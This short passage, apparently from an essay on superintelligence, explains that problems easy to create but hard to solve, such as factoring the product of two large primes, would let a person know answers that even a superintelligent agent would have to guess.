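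On most of these problems, people couldn't predict the agent's errors, because they couldn't find the answers either. The exceptions are problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. For example, a person with a laptop can find two 1,000-digit prime numbers and multiply them almost immediately, but nobody knows a way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. If there is no such method, a superintelligence running on ordinary computers would have to guess most of the primes' digits, even though the person who chose them would know them all.
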